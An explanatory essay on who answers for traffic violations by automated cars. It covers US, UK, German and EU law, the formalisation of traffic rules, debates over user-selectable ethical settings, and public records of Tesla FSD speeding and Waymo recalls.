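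According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the car news site Electrek, the police replied that driver assistance does not replace the driver, whether the car has adaptive cruise control, lane keeping or full self-driving. Their statement is not a court ruling, but it follows from the kind of system involved, because Full Self-Driving needs a person to supervise it, and that person is legally the driver even when software controls the speed.

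The driver had limited control over that speed, however. Earlier versions of the software let drivers set how far the car could depart from the speed limit. According to the same summary, version 14 replaced this setting with a fixed list of driving profiles, one of which, "Mad Max", deliberately exceeds the limit. Owners asked for the old setting back, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, refused. Drivers can therefore choose only among the manufacturer's profiles, and they pay the fine if the one they choose breaks the law.

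There is a reasonable case for holding the driver responsible when the system speeds, because the driver can see the speedometer, choose a calmer profile, brake, or switch the system off. But a manufacturer that sells a profile designed to speed makes the violation more likely and doesn't get the ticket. Regulators have to use other measures against the manufacturer, such as recalls or refusing approval. Sweden recommended that the EU reject Full Self-Driving unless Tesla stopped it from speeding, according to the Chinese summary. California also restricts advertising that would lead a reasonable buyer to think a driver assistance system makes the car autonomous.

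If a car learned its driving style from its owner, the driver's legal position would not change, but supervising the car could be harder. In Basu and colleagues' first experiment, about half the participants failed to recognise their own driving when they rode with it. An owner might be answerable for late braking without knowing that the car had this habit or had learned it from them.

### The passenger who is running late

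A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to monitor its speed. If the passenger says "I'm late" and the taxi speeds, the police have no driver to ticket. To address this, California created a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which an officer who sees an alleged traffic violation can issue to the manufacturer (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 38752*). The DMV's regulations put the statute into effect on 1 July 2026.

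The officer records the alleged violation, its time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

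The notice carries no set penalty. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, contrasts this with a ticket given to a human driver, who pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. The paper also describes the DMV's response to a notice as unclear. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute it. An earlier draft of the bill, summarised in LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, would have required officers to cite the manufacturer for the violation.

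Violations can still cost the company money. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It can now also limit the size of a company's fleet, where it drives and at what speed, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A speeding ticket corrects one driver at most, but a set of notices showing that a company's taxis roll through stop signs would point to a fault in every car running the same software. A limit on the fleet would cost the company far more than a fine. The DMV can act on these notices only if it receives them. After a traffic stop, it relies on the company to forward the notice, although officers who issue one in other circumstances must send the DMV a copy.

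This procedure doesn't involve the passenger, so the company has good reason to limit what a passenger's request can change. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an aggressive instruction lowered the time-to-collision threshold at which the model's safety reward stopped. A company that deployed such a model in California would still have to certify that it had designed the car to obey traffic law. If the car broke that law, the company couldn't pass the notice on to the passenger who gave the instruction.

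The owner of a private driverless car cannot insist on keeping a familiar driving style either. When the manufacturer releases an update needed for safety or to comply with a change in the law, it must not let the car drive itself on public roads until the update is installed. An owner who preferred how the car merged before the update has to drive it manually or accept the new behaviour.

### Britain's user-in-charge

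The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a role called the user-in-charge, which falls between the supervising driver and the taxi passenger. This person sits at the controls while an authorised feature drives without anyone monitoring the road, in case the car prompts them to take over.

While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lists the exceptions. The immunity ends if the car has asked the person to take over and the time to do so has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the person has chosen to leave. People also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorised. The immunity does not extend to the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence.

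The exceptions to the immunity do not include choosing a brisk driving style, so a user-in-charge who selected an authorised "sporty" setting would apparently keep the immunity if the car then broke the speed limit. A driver in Parker who selected a similar setting gets a ticket. Responsibility moves to the authorised self-driving entity, the company generally responsible for keeping the car safe and legal. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems.

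Under the Act, a car travels "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This sets an explicit limit on risk, which a penalty in an objective can't do, although the Act gives no figure for it. Yet a single infraction allows the transport secretary to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The secretary can also require the company to explain how and why the infraction happened. The company would find this easier with a planner that records each rule it relaxes, as Hajieghrary and colleagues' does, than with a neural network whose behaviour comes from thousands of preference pairs.

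Very little of this applied to anyone in 2026. The government can't authorise a car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and in August the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marked the section on that statement as not in force. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in June and took comments until 9 September. A 2018 law allowed ministers to list cars as automated, but as Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June, the list was empty. Driverless taxis can be approved separately through government permits, which in London also need the consent of the city's transport authority. Companies were testing in London in October but had not yet opened a passenger service, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

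### Germany and the European Union

Since 2017, Germany's road traffic act has treated a person who switches on a highly automated driving function as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over promptly when the car signals them to or when something has obviously gone wrong.

Amendments to the German act in 2021 allowed cars without a driver in approved areas. Such a car must follow traffic law by itself. If it could continue only by breaking a rule, it has to put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, who monitors the car remotely and decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. In the case of the blocked lane and the solid line, Censi and colleagues would have engineers rank the two rules in advance, whereas the act leaves the decision to the supervisor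 when the conflict arises and gives the passenger no say. The vehicle's keeper, normally its owner or operator, is liable for injuries and damage whether or not anyone was at fault.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out what a manufacturer must show before it can sell a fully automated vehicle, including that the system complies with the traffic rules of the country where it drives. National law, not the regulation, determines who pays a fine.

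| Situation | Who chooses the style | Who answers for a traffic violation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised car, Colorado | Driver, from the manufacturer's menu | Driver | Police enforce it now |
| Driverless taxi, California | Company, perhaps with passenger requests | Manufacturer, by notice with no set fine | In effect since 1 July 2026 |
| User-in-charge, Britain | User, from authorised settings | Authorised self-driving entity | Enacted, but no car can yet be authorised |
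| Driverless car, Germany | Manufacturer or operator | Keeper for damages, with duties on manufacturer and technical supervisor | Law in place since 2021 |

### A rule that a formula can express

All these laws assume that a company can build a car that obeys traffic rules, but traffic rules are written for people. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Althoff and colleagues (2020) translated German motorway rules into temporal logic, using legal texts and court decisions to fill in what the rules leave open. They checked the formalized rules against recordings of real motorway traffic.

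Following distance translates well. German law requires a driver to keep far enough back to be able to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. In simplified form, the rule becomes

□(same lane ∧ other car ahead ∧ no recent cut-in → gap ≥ d_safe)

At every moment, if another car is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in, the gap must be at least d_safe. The cut-in condition is needed because a driver can lose a safe gap through no fault of their own when someone else pulls into it. The formula gives that driver a few seconds to restore it. The safe gap is a simpler version of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, without the assumption that the rear car accelerates while it is reacting:

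d_safe = v_r·δ + v_r² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here δ is the reaction time, and b_r and b_f are how hard the rear and front cars can brake.

Someone still has to choose the numbers, and the safe gap varies widely with that choice. If both cars travel at 100 km/h and can brake equally hard, and the rear car reacts in half a second, the safe gap is 14 metres. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, with the cautious values used earlier, gives 69 metres. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres of half their speedometer reading, which is 50 metres here, and fines begin below 25. A driver 30 metres behind the next car, or about one second, therefore has enough room by the first calculation but too little by the second, and is closer than the rule of thumb advises but not close enough to be fined.

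How often human drivers appear to break a formalised rule depends partly on the values chosen for the formula. The same recorded motorway traffic could look mostly lawful with one assumed reaction time and mostly unlawful with another. If an engineer chooses values so that most recorded drivers comply, common habits define the law, much as they do when algorithms infer rules from demonstrations. The strictest values make the car drop back each time another driver moves into the gap ahead, which its passengers may well find exasperating.

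### A duty that resists translation

German law also requires road users to show constant caution and mutual consideration, and not to endanger others or hinder them more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. British and American courts ask whether a driver took reasonable care, which no variable represents.

Parts of the duty of care can be written as a formula. A car passing a parked van should be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 10 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², its speed v in m/s must satisfy 0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 10, which limits it to about 30 km/h. But if a ball rolls out from behind the van, a careful driver slows down further, because a child may be following it. An engineer can add rules for balls, loose dogs and ice-cream vans, but the list will still be incomplete. People apply the duty to situations that nobody has listed, and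 courts decide afterwards whether they applied it well.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the draft safety principles, reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of the phrase. Members of the public in six workshops often found it ambiguous but readily described how such a driver behaves. The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that early British fleets would be too small to show whether a car had met it.

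The draft therefore lists ten behavioural principles, such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated vehicles with drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches allow expert judgment where a formula would fail, but they make it harder for a manufacturer to know before the assessment whether its "brisk" setting will count as careful.

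Two of the draft principles apply directly to learned preferences. The first requires cars to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including speed limits. Under the tenth, when a company uses data from human drivers to judge whether its car is safe, the data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Recordings of an owner who habitually drives 10 mph over the limit would be poor evidence that a car trained on them is safe, however closely the car matched the owner's taste. Comfort has only a small place in the principles. The second principle includes smooth driving as part of keeping control of the vehicle, and the department left passenger wellbeing to other parts of the regulatory system.

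### Settings that move risk onto other people

Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed giving users a much larger choice. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) describe an "ethical knob" that would let a passenger decide whose lives the car favours in an unavoidable accident. The settings range from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial, to egoistic, which favours those inside.

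The knob is an ordinary weight in an objective. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, and driving straight on carries a 30% risk of killing the pedestrian and a 1% risk of killing the passenger. Swerving into a barrier spares the pedestrian but carries a 10% risk of killing the passenger. If the passenger's life counts r times as much as the pedestrian's, the expected harm is 0.30 + 0.01r for driving on and 0.10r for swerving. A car that minimizes expected harm swerves when r is below about 3.3, so it swerves at an impartial setting of r = 1 and drives on at an egoistic setting of r = 5.

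Emergencies like this are rare, but the same trade-off occurs in ordinary driving on a smaller scale. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist can move 20 centimetres towards either. A driving-style setting such as "assertive" could shift a little risk to cyclists on every trip, even though it isn't presented as an ethical choice.

Contissa and colleagues argue partly from law. Many legal systems excuse a person in mortal danger who saves their own life at another's expense. A programmer who makes that decision years earlier is in no danger and could hardly claim the excuse, whereas the knob returns the decision to the person whose life is at stake. But someone who sets the knob in the driveway isn't in danger either. A better defense of the knob is that the car must have some weighting, people disagree deeply about what it should be, and a single official setting would impose one moral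 view on all of them.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue in *Autonomous Cars* for a single mandatory setting, on the grounds that free choice would leave everyone worse off. Their reasoning is that of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With invented numbers for your own yearly risk of death per million people, it looks like this:

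| | Other cars are impartial | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car is impartial | 2 | 4 |
| Your car protects you | 1 | 3 |

A protective setting lowers your risk by 1 in either column, so you choose it. Everyone else does the same, and you all face a risk of 3 instead of 2. The same pattern holds with other numbers. If the impartial setting minimises total harm, any departure from it must harm other people more than it spares the person who chose it. A mandatory impartial setting gets everyone to 2. Pedestrians have an even stronger reason to want one, because other people's settings put them at risk and they have no setting of their own.

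The best-known evidence on what people want is *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred a car for themselves that would protect its passengers. In another survey, participants rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 59 out of 100 if the government did not require such sacrifices, and 21 if it did.

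Both sides can use these results. For Gogoll and Müller, they illustrate the dilemma, since people approve of the impartial setting in general but would abandon it individually. Defenders of the knob can use them to argue that a mandatory setting could backfire. If automated cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents in the rare accidents it governs, a danger Bonnefon and colleagues raise themselves. Supporters of a mandatory setting can answer that the participants were imagining a certain death in a made-up scene, which is a poor guide to what they would do when buying a car. They can add that people board buses and taxis without asking how the driver would weigh their life against a pedestrian's.

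The 2022 EU regulation rules out the knob's egoistic setting in fully automated vehicles, because they may not put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. Its wording leaves an altruistic setting open. The regulation also prohibits weighing lives by personal characteristics such as age, and Germany's act contains a similar ban. The British draft is less strict. Under its sixth principle, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the draft does not define "disproportionate".

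The EU provision appears among the requirements for emergencies, so it does not settle how much room an "assertive" car must leave a cyclist. Regulators could set a fixed minimum level of caution and allow only settings that add to it, such as a longer following distance. Even these settings could affect other people. One respondent to the British government's 2025 call for evidence warned that human drivers may become more aggressive around a car that seems too cautious.

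## What vehicles on public roads show

Companies that run automated cars do not publish the objectives those cars follow, so someone who sees one break a rule seldom learns why. If a car drives through a 30 km/h zone at 44 km/h, it may have misread the sign, its designers may have decided that it should keep pace with other traffic, or it may have learned from recorded drives or people's ratings that going faster scores better. A bystander cannot tell which of these happened, and only the last would be evidence about learned preferences.

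Public records can still narrow the possible explanations for a car's behaviour. Sometimes the company has described a setting that produces the behaviour, the car's screen shows what the software recognised, or a manufacturer has had to tell a regulator what went wrong.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Speeding is easiest to explain when the owner has asked for it. Version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), the supervised system in the Parker traffic stop, has five driving profiles, from slowest to fastest: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla's October 2025 release notes describe Sloth only as slower than Chill, with more conservative lane choices, and Mad Max only as faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes. They don't give a top speed for any profile. After drivers reported that month that Mad Max went well over the speed limit, the National Highway Traffic Safety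 Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, said it was asking Tesla for information.

Choosing a profile is a much less precise way to express a preference than answering 20 comparisons. Each profile adjusts speed and lane changes together, so none suits an owner who likes to drive fast but stay in one lane. Tesla has not explained how the profiles work inside the network. They could change a target speed, the weights in an objective, or the kind of recorded drive that the network imitates. When a car in Mad Max exceeds the speed limit, it is therefore clear that Tesla allowed this and the owner selected the profile, but not what the network learned about speed.

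Sweden's objection to Tesla's FSD concerns a feature that lets the car exceed posted speed limits, according to newmobility.news' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026). InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports Tesla's position that the human driver is ultimately in control when using its Speed Offset setting. Tesla's argument is about who is responsible for the speeding, and neither side disputes that the speeding is deliberate.

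### A common habit, built in and removed

Tesla released an earlier set of profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, in 2021. The release notes warned that a car in Average or Assertive "may perform rolling stops", which are plainly illegal. Many people make rolling stops at quiet junctions, and Karagulle and colleagues wrote their stop-sign rule to exclude them.

Tesla described the function in a recall report in January 2022. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, the car could continue without stopping if it was travelling at no more than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), had a clear view and detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road into the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After two meetings with NHTSA that month, Tesla agreed to disable the function on nearly 54,000 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

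The cause is certain in this case because engineers wrote down the conditions under which the car would break the law, so a software update could easily switch the function off. If a network had learned to roll through stop signs by imitating drivers, there would be no such function to switch off, and its developers would have to change the training data, penalise the behaviour in further training, or add a separate check.

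### Slow streets in Belgium

The Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD for three days in July 2026. The test covered about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), gives results for three kinds of street.

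| Street | Speed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zones in the Brussels region | 30 km/h | Over the limit in 55% of sections, at an average of 44 km/h in those sections |
| Residential zones | 20 km/h | Over the limit in 42% of cases |
| Cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists | 30 km/h | Repeated attempts to overtake cyclists |

In many 30 km/h zones, the car recognised the sign correctly but then displayed a limit of 50 km/h on its screen. The software may have used an outdated map instead of the sign, or miscalculated how far the sign applies. In Belgium, an ordinary speed-limit sign applies only as far as the next junction, whereas a zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone. Software that treated a zone sign as an ordinary one would show 30 at the sign and a higher limit one street later.

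An average of 44 km/h is too fast for the zone but below the 50 km/h limit the car displayed. This fits a car following the wrong limit better than one that has learned to ignore limits. But the averages were higher in free-flowing traffic, so the car may sometimes have exceeded the displayed limit too.

Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that the screen showed the wrong limit in 90% of the 30 km/h zones and in all six cycle streets. The supervising driver had to abort several attempts to overtake a cyclist. The group also found that the car generally treated pedestrians and cyclists cautiously and often gave way to them, which is hard to reconcile with the headline. This caution does not mean that the car recognises streets where overtaking is illegal.

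The test covered only streets with low speed limits, so its percentages don't describe how FSD drives in general. The group also has a cause to promote, although it published videos of some of the incidents. Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Earlier in September, the month johanna.be published its results, Tesla had released a study reporting that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Both sets of results could be correct if the surrounding traffic is speeding too, but Tesla's defence judges FSD by other drivers' habits rather than by the legal limit.

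The Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must step in when the system makes a mistake. Stepping in is harder when the screen shows the wrong speed limit. The Dutch vehicle authority, which granted the first European approval, said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring.

### Red lights and school zones

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD over traffic violations. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Cars had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. By December 2025, the agency had counted about 80 violations and had asked Tesla for more data. The investigation was a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's formal process, so it did not imply that the agency had found a defect.

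The early reports suggest more than one cause. Some drivers said the car had failed to recognise the traffic signal or had displayed the wrong colour, which suggests a perception error. In other cases the car stopped at a red light and then set off before the light changed, which could be a perception error or a bad decision. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland, and Tesla told NHTSA it had taken action there. A learned tendency to run red lights would probably cause incidents at many junctions, so a cluster at one suggests that the junction's layout or the car's map was the cause.

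A 100-day test in Australia also found places that the software handled poorly. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a small bridge where the car weaved from side to side almost every time it crossed. The car also had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones. To obey such a limit, the car has to read the small print on the sign and work out whether the limit applies at that moment. A mistake at either step can make the car speed past a school, even if its objective penalizes speeding.

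### Waymo's cars in construction zones

US manufacturers must describe safety defects to NHTSA, and these filings are the most informative public record of why Waymo's driverless taxis break rules. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

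Waymo writes that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, which makes those incidents perception errors. It says the cars in the Bay Area may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

The second explanation is that the car wrongly ranks or weighs the things it should avoid. For example, if a slow lorry is ahead in the open lane and the penalty for getting close to it exceeds the penalty for entering a closed lane, the car will drive between the cones even though it has recognised them. This is the closest any of these public records comes to showing an objective at fault.

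In the first version of the report, filed with NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and new operating procedures without much detail. The amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo changed all of this at once, so we can't tell from the remedy which fault mattered more. Waymo also hasn't disclosed whether engineers set the old priorities by hand or the cars learned them from human driving or from raters. It left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty both times.

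Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software, but the problem recurred. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. Either the June update missed part of the problem or a later change brought it back.

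### California's freeway order

Two of the autumn incidents led the California DMV to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and announced the ban on 17 November, six days after it took effect, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban applies to both Waymo's testing permit and its passenger service permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

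Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A new recall covers 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

The incident with the highway patrol is harder to explain than a missed cone. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how officers in California create a gap in traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on. Drivers who have never seen this usually slow down and stay behind. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. It may not have recognised the vehicles as police, or it may have recognised them without treating the weaving as an instruction. Its designers may also never have written a rule for this situation, in which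 case a planner that rewards progress would treat the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake. A video of the incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Stopping, and staying stopped

Three other Waymo recalls help to distinguish what a car detects from what it does next. Waymo described two of them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Chinese news outlet 界面 described the third, which concerns police hand signals, in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026).

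| Recall | What the cars did | What this suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Drove past stopped buses, with their sensors working | A software fault that began with the release of 20 August 2025 | Whether the software misread the bus's signals or responded wrongly to them |
| Flooded roads | On faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane | A fault in the response | Whether engineers chose that response or it came from a trade-off in the score |
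| Hand signals | Stopped for an officer directing traffic, then might not stay stopped | The car reacted to the first signal | Whether it lost track of the officer or decided too soon that it could go |

The description of the defect in the flooding case, where the car slows down without stopping, fits two explanations. The software may treat the risk as a soft penalty, which the gain from continuing partly offsets. Engineers may also have chosen this response deliberately, because stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

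The hand-signal recall covers software older than an update of 17 September 2026, so Waymo had fixed the problem before it filed the recall. The school-bus recall began with an NHTSA investigation, opened after a media report of a car that failed to stop and stay stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). According to Waymo's recall report, no collisions occurred and the sensors for detecting people kept working as the cars passed the buses. Working sensors lower the risk, but the law requiring drivers to stop is still needed because a child can run out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them in time.

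### The crash record

By contrast, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, in an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 that Fortune reported in November. Rivers cites another Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo's researchers explained their method in earlier versions of the analysis. They count every crash involving one of the company's driverless cars in which someone reported an injury, no matter who was at fault, and divide by the miles driven. They calculate the human rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, adjusting for where within those areas Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human rate because many crashes never reach the police. The US government estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

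That last adjustment, dividing by 0.68, raises the human crash rate by 47%. If the 2026 analysis used the same correction, removing it would reduce Waymo's advantage only from 82% to about 74%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation as well. If human drivers had, say, 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 194, and chance would typically move a count that size by about 14 in either direction. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Americans die in traffic at a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

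There are better reasons for caution. Waymo decides where its cars drive and can withdraw them when conditions are bad. The human figure includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were on other roads, and the average is weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

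Tesla's crash comparisons are much weaker evidence. A person supervises FSD and can prevent a crash by braking, so the results describe the software and the driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch it on. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, its dashboard of FSD safety data, that its comparison doesn't control for factors such as time of day or traffic complexity. It partly makes up for this with a separate study on fixed routes in six European cities. Tesla's leaders have claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, but Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* describes several invalid comparisons behind such statistics.

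### How a low crash rate and repeated violations can both be true

A crash rate is an average over all miles driven, and most miles don't include a police officer directing traffic or a partly closed freeway. A car that reacts quickly and never gets tired or drunk can avoid most ordinary collisions, which account for most of the crash rate, and still fail nearly every time it encounters a rare situation.

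Most violations also end without a crash. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November happened too late to be included in Waymo's analysis. Even if a quarter of them had injured someone, including them would have raised the total in the example only from 194 crashes to about 197, and the advantage over human drivers would have stayed at about 82%.

None of those 11 incidents ended in a collision, but that is only weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 incidents (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The true risk is probably much lower than 24%, but 11 incidents are too few to show it.

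Violations by automated cars also tend to cluster because the cars run the same software. A human driver who misreads a row of cones sends one car into a construction zone, while Waymo's software sent seven in one day. This endangers road workers who rely on the closure, and reducing ordinary crashes elsewhere doesn't protect them. The DMV can therefore reasonably treat repeated incursions as an urgent hazard even if Waymo's cars are, on average, much safer than human drivers.

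Neither kind of record is good evidence of how well a car has learned human preferences. Good sensors and cautious hard constraints could keep the crash rate low even if the car's objective was badly learned. A car that had learned its passengers' preferences perfectly could also commit repeated violations because a rule was missing.

### What companies would have to disclose

To find the cause of a violation, an investigator would need to know what the car detected, which trajectories it considered, how it scored each one, which rules applied, and which driving profile and software version it was using. Police and bystanders can't supply most of this, and California's notices of noncompliance don't require it.

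In the incident with the highway patrol, for instance, a log might show that staying behind scored 0.61 and passing on the shoulder scored 0.66. If the software had labelled the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, the investigator could correct the label and run the planner again. If staying behind then scored higher, the violation would have come from perception. If passing still scored higher, the fault would lie in the objective or in a missing rule. If staying behind had never been among the candidates, the fault would lie in the part of the planner that generates trajectories.

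To show whether a car learned a faulty objective from people, the company would have to disclose which weights its engineers set by hand and which came from demonstrations, comparisons or raters. It could then retrain the system without the human data and replay the incident. If the violation disappeared, the learned preferences probably contributed to it, though retraining can change other behaviour too.

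Such tests are harder with a network that turns camera images directly into a trajectory, because it may have no separate label to correct or list of scores to read. Investigators could instead change one thing at a time in a simulated copy of the scene, such as the officer's uniform or the selected profile, and see which change stops the violation. In Belgium, anyone with a car and a few days could repeat the same streets with each available speed setting, without Tesla's help, which would show how much of the speeding depends on the owner's choice.

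Companies have understandable reasons not to publish their objectives and training data, since competitors and lawyers for people injured in crashes would read them. They could give the material to regulators in confidence. Filling in the empty field on NHTSA's form would require less disclosure. A sentence stating whether the car had recognised the cones before it drove between them would distinguish between the two explanations that Waymo joined with "and/or".
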